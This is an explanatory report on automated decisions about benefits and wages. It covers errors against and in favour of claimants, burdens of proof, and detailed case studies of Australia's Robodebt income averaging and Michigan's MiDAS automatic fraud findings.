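# Automated decisions on benefits, wages and leave, and who bears their errors

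## Legal entitlements, automated decisions and the two directions of error

In public administration, automated decision-making means using a computer system to do all or part of the work of an official decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), includes systems that make a decision outright and systems that recommend one, summarise a file or gather facts for an official. Governments use such systems to decide claims for benefits and care. Employers use payroll and leave software to work out what they owe their staff.

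Most of these decisions concern entitlements, which are payments, services or periods of leave that the law requires the payer to give to anyone who meets stated conditions. A benefits office must pay everyone who qualifies, and an employer must pay wages for hours worked, whereas a bank may turn down a sound borrower because it has lent enough that month. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare, or were about to, without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that people who meet the conditions for welfare have a legal right to it under the statute, and that officials could not escape the Constitution's demands by calling it a privilege.

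In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords dealt with a Northern Irish fund that made some payments at officials' discretion and others under regulations. The regulated payments included funeral costs, and claimants who met the conditions had a right to them. Deciding whether a claimant met the conditions could still involve judgement. For funeral costs, it had to be "reasonable" for that person to have taken on the bill. An entitlement removes the payer's choice about paying once the conditions are met, but there may still be much to dispute about whether they are met.

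### One claim from start to finish

Mara, an invented claimant, cooks in a café and rents a flat. Her country pays 300 a month towards the rent of any adult tenant who earns less than 1,500 a month, and she earns 1,100.

Mara applies online, giving her age, rent, employer and pay. The agency runs a data match, which compares her answers with the records that other bodies hold about her, such as the tax office, and finds no differences. A rules engine, a program that applies fixed written rules to recorded facts, then tests the claim against each condition in turn and approves it. That result becomes the agency's decision. The agency sends her a notice with the amount, the reasons and the changes she has to report, and the first payment follows a week later.

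Eight months later, the agency checks old claims. It cannot check them all, so a program gives each a risk score, which estimates how likely the claim is to contain error or fraud, and staff select those with the highest scores, including Mara's. The café's owner had set up a new company in the spring, and for three months his accountant reported her wages under both company names, so the tax file shows her with two jobs and earnings of 2,200. The agency sends a message to her online account asking her to explain the second job within 21 days, but Mara never opens it. After the deadline, the system issues a default finding, a decision against her because she did not answer. The rules engine then calculates that the agency owed her nothing for those three months, because 2,200 is more than 1,500. The agency records an overpayment debt of 900 and recovers it by cutting her current payments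 by 100 a month. Mara finds out when she doesn't have enough money for rent. She appeals and sends in payslips and bank statements, and five months later a tribunal cancels the debt.

The error came from the tax records, which listed a job that did not exist. The rules and arithmetic were applied correctly to that false record.

Software can be used at any step in this chain. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies, covers data matching, preliminary assessments, recommendations and complete decisions. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), adds cases where a staff member signs off the computer's recommendation without significant analysis of their own. The department also explains that Australian courts generally use the word "decision" for the act that finally settles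 a matter, not for conclusions reached along the way. On that reading, Mara could challenge the debt as a decision, but probably not the data match that produced it. The department accepts that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as the outcome.

### The two directions of error

Mara's false debt is an error against the claimant, which is an adverse decision (a refusal, cut, suspension, debt or penalty) about someone who was entitled. If she really had a second job and the tax file had missed it, the agency would have kept paying her. That would have been an error in the claimant's favour, which is a payment to someone who was not entitled to it.

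These errors do different kinds of harm. In *Goldberg* the Court observed that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that having to find food and rent each day makes it harder for that person to contest the decision. An error against the claimant therefore weakens the person with the strongest reason to correct it. New York repaid money wrongly withheld if a recipient won a full hearing, but repayment could not reverse any eviction in the meantime.

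An error in the claimant's favour costs the public, or an employer, money. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, because they would have no assets to repay it from. It still required a hearing before payments stopped, because it judged that eligible people had more at stake.

An error in the claimant's favour can later become a debt. The law in *Kerr* allowed the department to recover benefit it had paid because of a misstatement or omission, even an innocent one. A family can spend the money in good faith and have to repay it a year later.

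Payers also measure the two errors unequally. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), estimates that in the year to March 2026 it overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4%. Its separate *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that existing claimants could have received another £3.7 billion if they had reported their circumstances accurately. The department used to count such shortfalls as underpayments, but it reclassified them because, under benefit law, nobody is eligible for an increase before supplying the right information.

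That is a defensible reading of the statute, but it makes the accounts lopsided. The department still counts an overpayment when a claimant mistakenly fails to report a change that would have lowered the award, but it no longer counts an underpayment when the unreported change would have raised it. Shortfalls come to about half the value of overpayments with the £3.7 billion included, and about an eighth without it. Auditors focus on overpayments. The National Audit Office's study *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), which left out underpayments, notes that the head of the office has entered a formal reservation on the department's accounts for 37 years because of fraud and error.

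The published error rate for American unemployment insurance has a similar gap. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* reports an improper payment rate that combines overpayments and underpayments but leaves out workers who were refused outright, because they received no payment to measure. The department runs a separate programme that re-examines samples of denials, with new interviews. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, used its data to show that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled on the law and the facts. The programme does not estimate the money these workers lost, so O'Rourke took an estimate from a 1998 pilot study, which suggested losses of more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

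Some of these denials look much like Mara's debt. In Georgia, about 35% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper in 2023, and wrong wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in them (on a sample of only 146 cases).

### The two burdens of proof

When a record is wrong or missing, the result depends on who has to prove what, and lawyers split that duty in two. Suppose a shopper returns a kettle to a shop that gives refunds within 30 days, and the shop asks for the receipt. The shopper has the burden of production, the duty to provide evidence. She finds the receipt, but coffee has blotted out part of the date. She may have bought the kettle 25 days ago or 35, and nothing else settles it. The burden of persuasion falls on whoever loses when the evidence leaves the point undecided.

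In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide who should win a claim for work injuries or black lung disease when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule, which favored the claimant. One claim came from the widow of Michael Santoro, who had injured his back and neck at work and died of nerve cancer not long after. A judge found the evidence on each side equally convincing and awarded her benefits. The Supreme Court rejected the rule because a federal statute puts the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the award, so the widow lost on the same evidence.

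Thomas Kerr, by contrast, won his case in the House of Lords. He had claimed a payment for his brother's funeral. The rules excluded him if another sibling had been equally close to the dead man and was not on a qualifying benefit. When the department asked Kerr whether his siblings received any, he did not know, because the family had been out of touch for more than 20 years. An appeal tribunal ruled that he had to prove the point and rejected his claim. The Lords ordered the department to pay, because it could have traced the siblings in its own records from a name and a date of birth but had never asked Kerr for the dates. The judges held that a payer that has not asked the right questions cannot use the resulting ignorance to defeat a claim.

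Mara's agency did nearly the reverse. It alleged that she had a second job, but she had to produce evidence that the job did not exist, and she lost when she produced none. Both burdens shifted to her because of a 21-day timer and a default setting, not because of any statute.

### Why payers automate

The UK department pays around 24.3 million people, so some automation is unavoidable. Reducing delay is another reasonable motive, since a correct decision that arrives late also leaves a household short of money. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund says in *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* that the Social Security Administration wants help with disability claims because medical records are increasingly complex and staff are limited.

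Staff also make errors. The Australian Attorney-General's Department repeats a 2004 finding that complicated and frequently amended legislation, staff turnover and work pressure make errors likely, and it argues that well-designed software can treat like cases alike. In the US, Government Executive (2025) reported that nearly half of denied disability claims succeed when applicants appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who give up, so this is not an error rate for all denials, but it still reflects poorly on the manual process.

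Some claimants do commit fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions attributes overpayments worth 2.2% of spending, or nearly £7 billion, to fraud, although its definition includes cases where reviewers only suspected fraudulent intent. In Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, undeclared earnings, partners and savings made up over 60% of the total. Claimants know about these things but the department does not, which is why it is interested in records held by others.

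### Rules engines, risk scores and language models

A rules engine applies "if this, then that" rules, such as approving a payment if the applicant is over 18 or refusing it if earnings exceed the limit. People write the rules, and anyone with access to them can in principle trace a result back to its cause. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government is of this relatively simple kind. These systems typically go wrong because a rule misstates or oversimplifies the law, or because a correct rule is given a wrong fact, and they repeat the error for everyone in the same position. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks.

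Developers can write a risk score by hand or use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one. Even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result from a learned score. The score describes cases that resemble the new one, so a high score is a reason to look at a file but is not evidence that the person did anything wrong. If past investigators concentrated on one group, the program may learn to do the same.

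Language models, which produce text in response to text, are the newest of these systems, and so far many of them assist with decisions without making them. Government Executive (2026) described a tool built on Anthropic's model Claude that answers American food-aid caseworkers' policy questions with cited sources and leaves eligibility to them. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) covered a pilot in which an AI agent fills in benefit application forms. Some agencies have gone further. Ho, Martin and colleagues cite a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in one month. They count this among the hasty experiments of an understaffed civil service. Language models can also be combined with rule-based systems. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered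 Rules as Code* summarises four experiments in using them to turn American food-aid and health-cover policy into code for eligibility systems.

The best-known failures came mostly from the simpler end of this range. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit recipients using arithmetic on their tax records. Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings automatically. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which families on childcare benefit to investigate. Only the Dutch system depended on a learned model, which was small by current standards. The harm from Robodebt and MiDAS came from fixed rules, matched records and deadlines, and a payer can still put all of these around a far more capable model.

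## How Australia's Robodebt filled in missing income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and pursued both current and former benefit recipients. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled benefit policy and legislation. According to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which a later government set up, the first budget measure covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

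Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, but they could give a single total for the financial year. The department therefore had fortnightly figures from the claimant but only an annual figure from the employer. Robodebt filled in the missing fortnightly figures by dividing the employer's total evenly across fortnights.

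### From tax record to debt collector

The process began with a data match. In the 2017 version, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the department added up a person's pay from all employers for the year and multiplied the total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit. It compared the result with the earnings the person had reported and sent a letter if the two differed.

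In the online version, launched in 2016, the department sent people letters telling them to confirm or correct the tax office's figures online. Correcting them could mean finding payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The Royal Commission found that the staff who designed the process had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

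Many people never saw a letter because the department sent it to the last address it held or to an online account that a former claimant no longer checked. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that about 60% of people in the 2015 pilot did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the budget process had assumed.

When people did not answer, the system divided their annual pay evenly over the period their employer had given, often the full year of 26 fortnights. It did the same when people logged on and confirmed the annual total. Many confirmed it because it was correct, and nobody warned them that their answer would lead to a debt.

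The system then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as though the average were the person's actual income. Anything the department had paid above this amount became a debt, often with a 10% penalty, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation. The department deducted repayments from current benefits, sent debt collectors after former claimants and took their tax refunds. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

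Haste caused further errors. The system sometimes failed to match an employer's name across two records and counted the same earnings twice, much as in the invented example of Mara.

### The arithmetic of an average

A simplified example, in which all figures are illustrative, shows what the division does. Someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. The job then ends, and the person spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Under the benefit rules, a person can earn A$150 a fortnight without any reduction (the "free area") and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

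The tax record shows A$20,800 for the year, which comes to A$800 a fortnight when divided by 26.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Overpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,600 | A$800 | None, as no benefit was payable |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$800 | A$325 each, A$4,225 in all |

A$800 exceeds the free area by A$650, and half of that excess is A$325. The true debt is zero, but a 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$4,647.50.

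The same tax record would also fit a person who earned A$800 every fortnight of the year and hid all of it while on benefit. That person really would owe A$4,225. Because the annual total is the same in both cases, even careful arithmetic cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one.

Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Suppose someone on benefit all year earns A$1,600 in one fortnight and conceals it. Spread over the year, that is about A$62 a fortnight, which is inside the free area, so the calculation produces no debt. Under the same rules, the real overpayment could be as much as A$725.

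### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato worked for a café company in the 2011–12 financial year. She began full-time study in February 2012, and from April she received Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or over. She reported her earnings, and the department had paid her A$2,882.20 by the end of June.

Five years later, the department obtained her tax data, found a discrepancy and wrote to an address she had left in 2014. She had not told the department about the move because, as a former claimant, she did not have to. By this time the department had put a compliance officer back into the process. The officer left Amato a voicemail one morning and another the next, and 53 minutes after the second call applied the average. The parties to her later court case agreed on the sum:

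A$24,811 ÷ 366 days = A$67.79 a day, and 14 days at that rate = A$949.05 a fortnight.

Replacing the earnings she had reported for each fortnight with A$949.05 produced a debt of A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. The debt was A$42 more than all the Austudy she had received, because the officer had included a fortnight for which the department never paid her.

In September 2018 the department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out from her accountant the following January. When she phoned about it, a staff member checked the file and removed the extra fortnight but didn't change the averaging, so she still owed A$2,504.42 and a smaller penalty.

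Amato sued in June 2019. In July the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for the actual figures, and the employer answered within a week. The figures showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight, which it then waived, and underpaid her by A$3.81 in the next. It had also underpaid her by A$482.83 for the fortnight before her payments began.

The officer in this case checked her file, as the instructions required, but the same instructions ruled out using the fortnightly earnings she had reported in 2012 unless she verified them in conversation. The department could not reach her, so it disregarded the only evidence it held about those fortnights.

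### Steady earnings were rare

An average gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor, examined how many people on benefit fitted that description, using departmental data that the Royal Commission had obtained for 2010–11 to 2018–19. He summarised his evidence in The Conversation. Among people who had income, those with stable income over the financial year made up:

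- less than 3% of people on youth payments
- around 5% of people on Newstart, the unemployment benefit, or on Austudy
- 5% to 10% of people on parenting payments.

Of the rest, more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200. Many were also on benefit for only part of the year. Around 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left.

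These figures describe people on benefit in general, not the people Robodebt pursued, so they cannot give the share of false debts. But the scheme's method of finding cases was more likely to flag honest claimants if their earnings were uneven. The first comparison would show a large discrepancy for an honest claimant who worked for half the year and claimed for the other half, but none for one with steady earnings, because the scaled annual figure would match the reported figure.

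By Whiteford's count, governments had also changed social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take irregular work, such as part-time and casual jobs.

### Why the averaged debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person owed the government money only if the Act provided for the debt, and the relevant section required that the person had not been entitled to the payment. For income-tested benefits, entitlement depended on the person's income in each fortnight. The Royal Commission explained that this rule followed from the benefit's purpose as well as the Act's wording, since the benefit exists to help people in the weeks when they have little or no income.

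Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which set out Amato's case, argued that an official could claim a debt only after finding that her income in particular fortnights was too high for the benefit she got. Her pay for a whole financial year could not support a finding about any one fortnight without evidence that she earned at an even rate. On this argument, the scheme reversed the burden of proof without authority from Parliament. The Act did allow officials to spread income over longer periods in certain defined situations, which made it harder to argue that they could do so in others.

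The government conceded before the hearing that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, according to the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In consent orders made in November 2019, the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

Justice Murphy (2021) made a more general declaration when he approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. Under it, a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and officials assumed, from averaged tax data alone, that the person had earned more than they reported. The declaration does not cover cases with other evidence, such as evidence that the person had probably earned a constant wage. Neither set of orders followed a contested hearing on the point, but by then the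 Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had reached the same view.

The penalty had a separate defect. The law allowed one where a claimant had failed to give information that a legal provision required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The department told people by letter that they needed to respond, but the letters were not formal notices under any provision that could compel an answer. Amato therefore incurred a penalty for not answering a request that she had never received and had no legal duty to answer.

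### What staff had done before

Before 2015, officials routinely matched data with the tax office and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The Royal Commission found that officers averaged income "relatively seldom", usually with the person's agreement and alongside other information suggesting that the result was reliable.

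Robodebt made that exception the default. The department could now establish a debt from tax data without confirmation from anyone, and the claimant had to disprove it. A 2014 internal proposal suggested promoting the change as regulatory relief for third parties, including the employers who had been answering the department's questions. The work of confirming income passed to claimants, who had no power to make an employer reply.

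The department also went back several years, assuming that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies were uncollected debts. But a discrepancy doesn't always mean that someone owes money, and the Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so reviews a year had probably already recovered most of the money worth recovering.

### The department's case

The department's main defence was that averaging was a last resort. It said it gave people the chance to correct the tax data and, if they did not, used the best evidence available. This defence has some merit, because an agency cannot leave every file open when a claimant won't answer, and some claimants did under-report. The Royal Commission accepted that some of the people the department pursued owed money.

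The department could have obtained better evidence by requiring employers to provide pay records, as Amato's employer did in seven days. Making hundreds of thousands of such requests would have taken a great deal of staff time, and the predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process. That explains why the department preferred averaging, but it does not make an average evidence. A person's failure to reply doesn't either, especially when the letter went to an old address.

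Before Robodebt, officials averaged income when they had some reason to think the person's pay was regular. A second defence of the scheme was that nothing had changed because officials had always averaged income, but only the calculation was the same.

The department also denied that its letters had an error rate, noting that about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics replied that this meant 20% were wrong, which was probably an underestimate. Averaging had produced most of the online scheme's debts, so the department was largely citing the method's own results as proof that it worked. A real test would have compared averaged debts with debts worked out from payslips.

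The department had made such a comparison in 2014, before the scheme began, and found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The Attorney-General's Department summary does not give the size of the differences, and some may have been small, but the result should have ended any claim that the two methods were equivalent.

### Legal advice and the tribunal

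In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials at Human Services relied on a section of the Act that permitted a form of averaging in specific circumstances, which they misread as a general permission. Ministers were still told in a February 2015 minute that the plan would need a change in the law. That would have meant changing the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and it would have met opposition in Parliament.

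The proposal that reached Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had criticised him for allowing Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had vanished.

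By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had work on the advice stopped because she was concerned that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was starting an investigation, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption body later cleared her of corrupt conduct too. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers. The opinion supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case.

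Officials gave the Ombudsman the new opinion first. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with the untrue explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the data. The plan had included that opportunity from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and it classed this as serious corrupt conduct too. It referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

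Meanwhile, the department was losing cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. According to the Royal Commission's count, reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases that averaging had produced an accurate debt, and it accepted averaging in 114 cases without examining the relevant law. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the scheme five times in 2017. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported his conclusion that people on benefits had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt.

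The department could keep losing these cases indefinitely because it applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging income for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other claimants could not find them. If the department had appealed, the dispute would have moved to a level where decisions were public, but it never did. The official who ran its internal reviews told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Murphy thought the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or testing them in court.

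He was more cautious about motive. In 2021 he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that a stuff-up is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy. The two later inquiries had access to internal documents and sworn testimony, and both found deliberate deception. Still, some of the scheme's designers were not lawyers and believed that averaging was allowed.

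In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove she owed it. Human Services could defend averaging in court, or recalculate her debt from other evidence, find that she owed nothing and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate but also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion, which came in September and went against the scheme.

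On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It later agreed to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected.

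## How Michigan's MiDAS found fraud automatically

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could take a fraud case from a mismatch in the records to the seizure of a tax refund with little or no work by staff. The agency applied an average similar to Robodebt's to the wages of jobless workers, and its software then issued findings that they had lied. The penalties were as high as four times the debt, while Robodebt often added 10%.

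After the 2008 financial crisis, the agency had reasons to look harder for overpayments. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's Auditor General found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, CSG Government Solutions, a contractor on the project, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

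### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

People on unemployment benefits reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported each worker's total pay for the quarter. MiDAS compared the two and flagged anyone who had both wages and benefits in the same quarter. This included many honest claimants, such as people who worked in April and claimed benefits after losing their jobs in May. The agency asked employers to break the pay down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, so the person seemed to have worked while claiming. Other cases began with an employer's objection, such as that a worker had quit and so did not qualify.

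MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits they were not entitled to. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers, including "I needed the money", "I thought my employer reported my earnings for me" and "Other". Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to respond, and those who used the post had 14.

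If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS issued a default finding of intentional fraud. If the claimant did reply, the software applied a chain of if-then rules called a "logic tree". It found fraud whenever the claimant chose "I needed the money" or answered that someone else had filed the claim or done the reporting, even if the claimant had also denied giving false information on purpose.

The penalty was twice the overpayment for a first finding below $500, and four times for repeat findings or sums of $500 or more. With the penalty added, a debt of $499 became a demand for $1,497, and a debt of $500 became a demand for $2,500. Interest ran at 1% a month. The legislature had set the 400% penalty by statute, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, so the agency could not lower it alone.

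Khadija Cole received benefits in the spring of 2014. She later got a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and she argued that the figures were identical because they were averages. MiDAS charged her $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case is not a proven false accusation. But dividing a quarterly total by 13 could not have shown what she earned in any one week.

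A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if the claimant did not pay, sent requests to the state and federal tax authorities for the person's refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages. It collected $5,983.71 from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, in this way.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had dealt with his protest. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

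The state's fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Overpayment and intent

Under Michigan law, a finding of fraud required both an overpayment by the agency and proof that the claimant had caused it through an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS treated evidence of an overpayment as proof that the claimant had caused it in this way.

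Suppose two people receiving unemployment benefits each earn $520 before tax in a week and report $430. One copied the figure from a bank statement, not knowing that the agency wanted pay before tax. The other knew the rule and gave the lower figure to keep more of the benefit. Their records are identical, and both owe something back, but only the second committed fraud. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what each person understood and decide whether to believe the explanation. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could do this.

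In such a case, the overpayment to the first person is an error in the claimant's favour, and the finding of fraud on the same claim is an error against the claimant. Recovering the overpayment corrects the first error. The penalty can raise the total owed to five times the overpayment, and it depends entirely on intent.

When wages had been averaged, it was not even certain that the claimant had been overpaid. The district court thought averaging could be an acceptable way to find cases to investigate, but that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged earnings was "neither fair nor impartial".

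The answers on the form were also poor evidence of fraud. Almost anyone out of work could truthfully choose "I needed the money", and "Someone else certified (reported) for me" could mean that a relative had helped with a website. Claimants who wanted to say they had done nothing wrong had no preset answer except "Other", though the form invited them to add a statement and evidence.

A claimant's failure to return the questionnaire suggests fraud only if the claimant received it and understood the accusation. In that case silence is some evidence, since a person who has lied has a reason not to answer. But a dishonest claimant who read the form could avoid the automatic finding by choosing "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason", while an honest one who had moved house and never received it could not. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment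 programmes, reviewed intentional fraud cases in Michigan and found that the computer had decided most of them because the claimant had not returned the form.

### Why people did not answer

MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. It emailed those who had chosen electronic messages, telling them to look at their account without mentioning eligibility or fraud. The system sometimes failed to send the questionnaire at all, according to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

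MiDAS sent mail to the last address on file. When mail came back, the agency did not mark the address as out of date, and MiDAS kept using it. Michelle Davison's first notice came back as undeliverable in November 2014. In December she phoned the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued a fraud finding against her.

The decision notices were also confusing. One explained the overpayment and another announced the fraud finding. They had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and did not refer to each other. The fraud notice did not explain why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally. Neither notice mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

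Michigan's Auditor General found in a July 2015 memorandum that the agency did not deal effectively with returned mail. The auditor repeated this finding in an April 2016 audit and added that the agency needed to do more to obtain supporting information and to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind an accusation. The auditor put this second failing in its most serious category.

Some claimants were careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails and neglected letters in her online account. Someone had opened that account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. The agency demanded $7,095 from her, plus a $28,380 penalty. Her carelessness may justify holding her to a deadline, but it also explains why she didn't reply, even if she had been honest about her claim.

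### What the 93% figure measures

In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, and upheld 1,462. The agency then reviewed cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the interim results, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones.

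| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim results, some staff involvement (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final results, decided by computer (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, referred to an investigator (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through an appeal. If the 40,195 computer decisions it covered include the first batch, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest, a lower rate than the well-known 93% for the first batch.

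The 93% figure is the share of fraud findings that were reversed on review. It does not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, and it does not mean that 93% of the accused owed no money. The Talent Investment Agency maintained that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In the interim results, only 5% of reversals were made because there had been no overpayment.

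That account came from the agency that had made the accusations, and it is weaker than it looks. In 72% of the interim reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Without one, the agency could not tell whether the person had worked in the weeks they claimed for, so the number of people who were overpaid is uncertain.

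Reversing a finding did not prove the claimant innocent either. In the review that ended in 2017, examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, and some of those claimants had probably lied. But Bridge Michigan reported that a separate check by the Auditor General had found fraud in only 8% of appealed claims.

The lower reversal rate in cases with staff involvement is a poor measure of how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases differed. Staff could also make a decision by following the same logic trees as the computer. In one case, an employee typed in a claimant's two-year-old handwritten answers, and the system closed the case about four hours later. The agency's witness saw no sign of automatic adjudication in that file. People disagreed throughout about what counted as automatic. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings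 might count, yet its final review classed 64% of the unappealed ones as resolved by computer.

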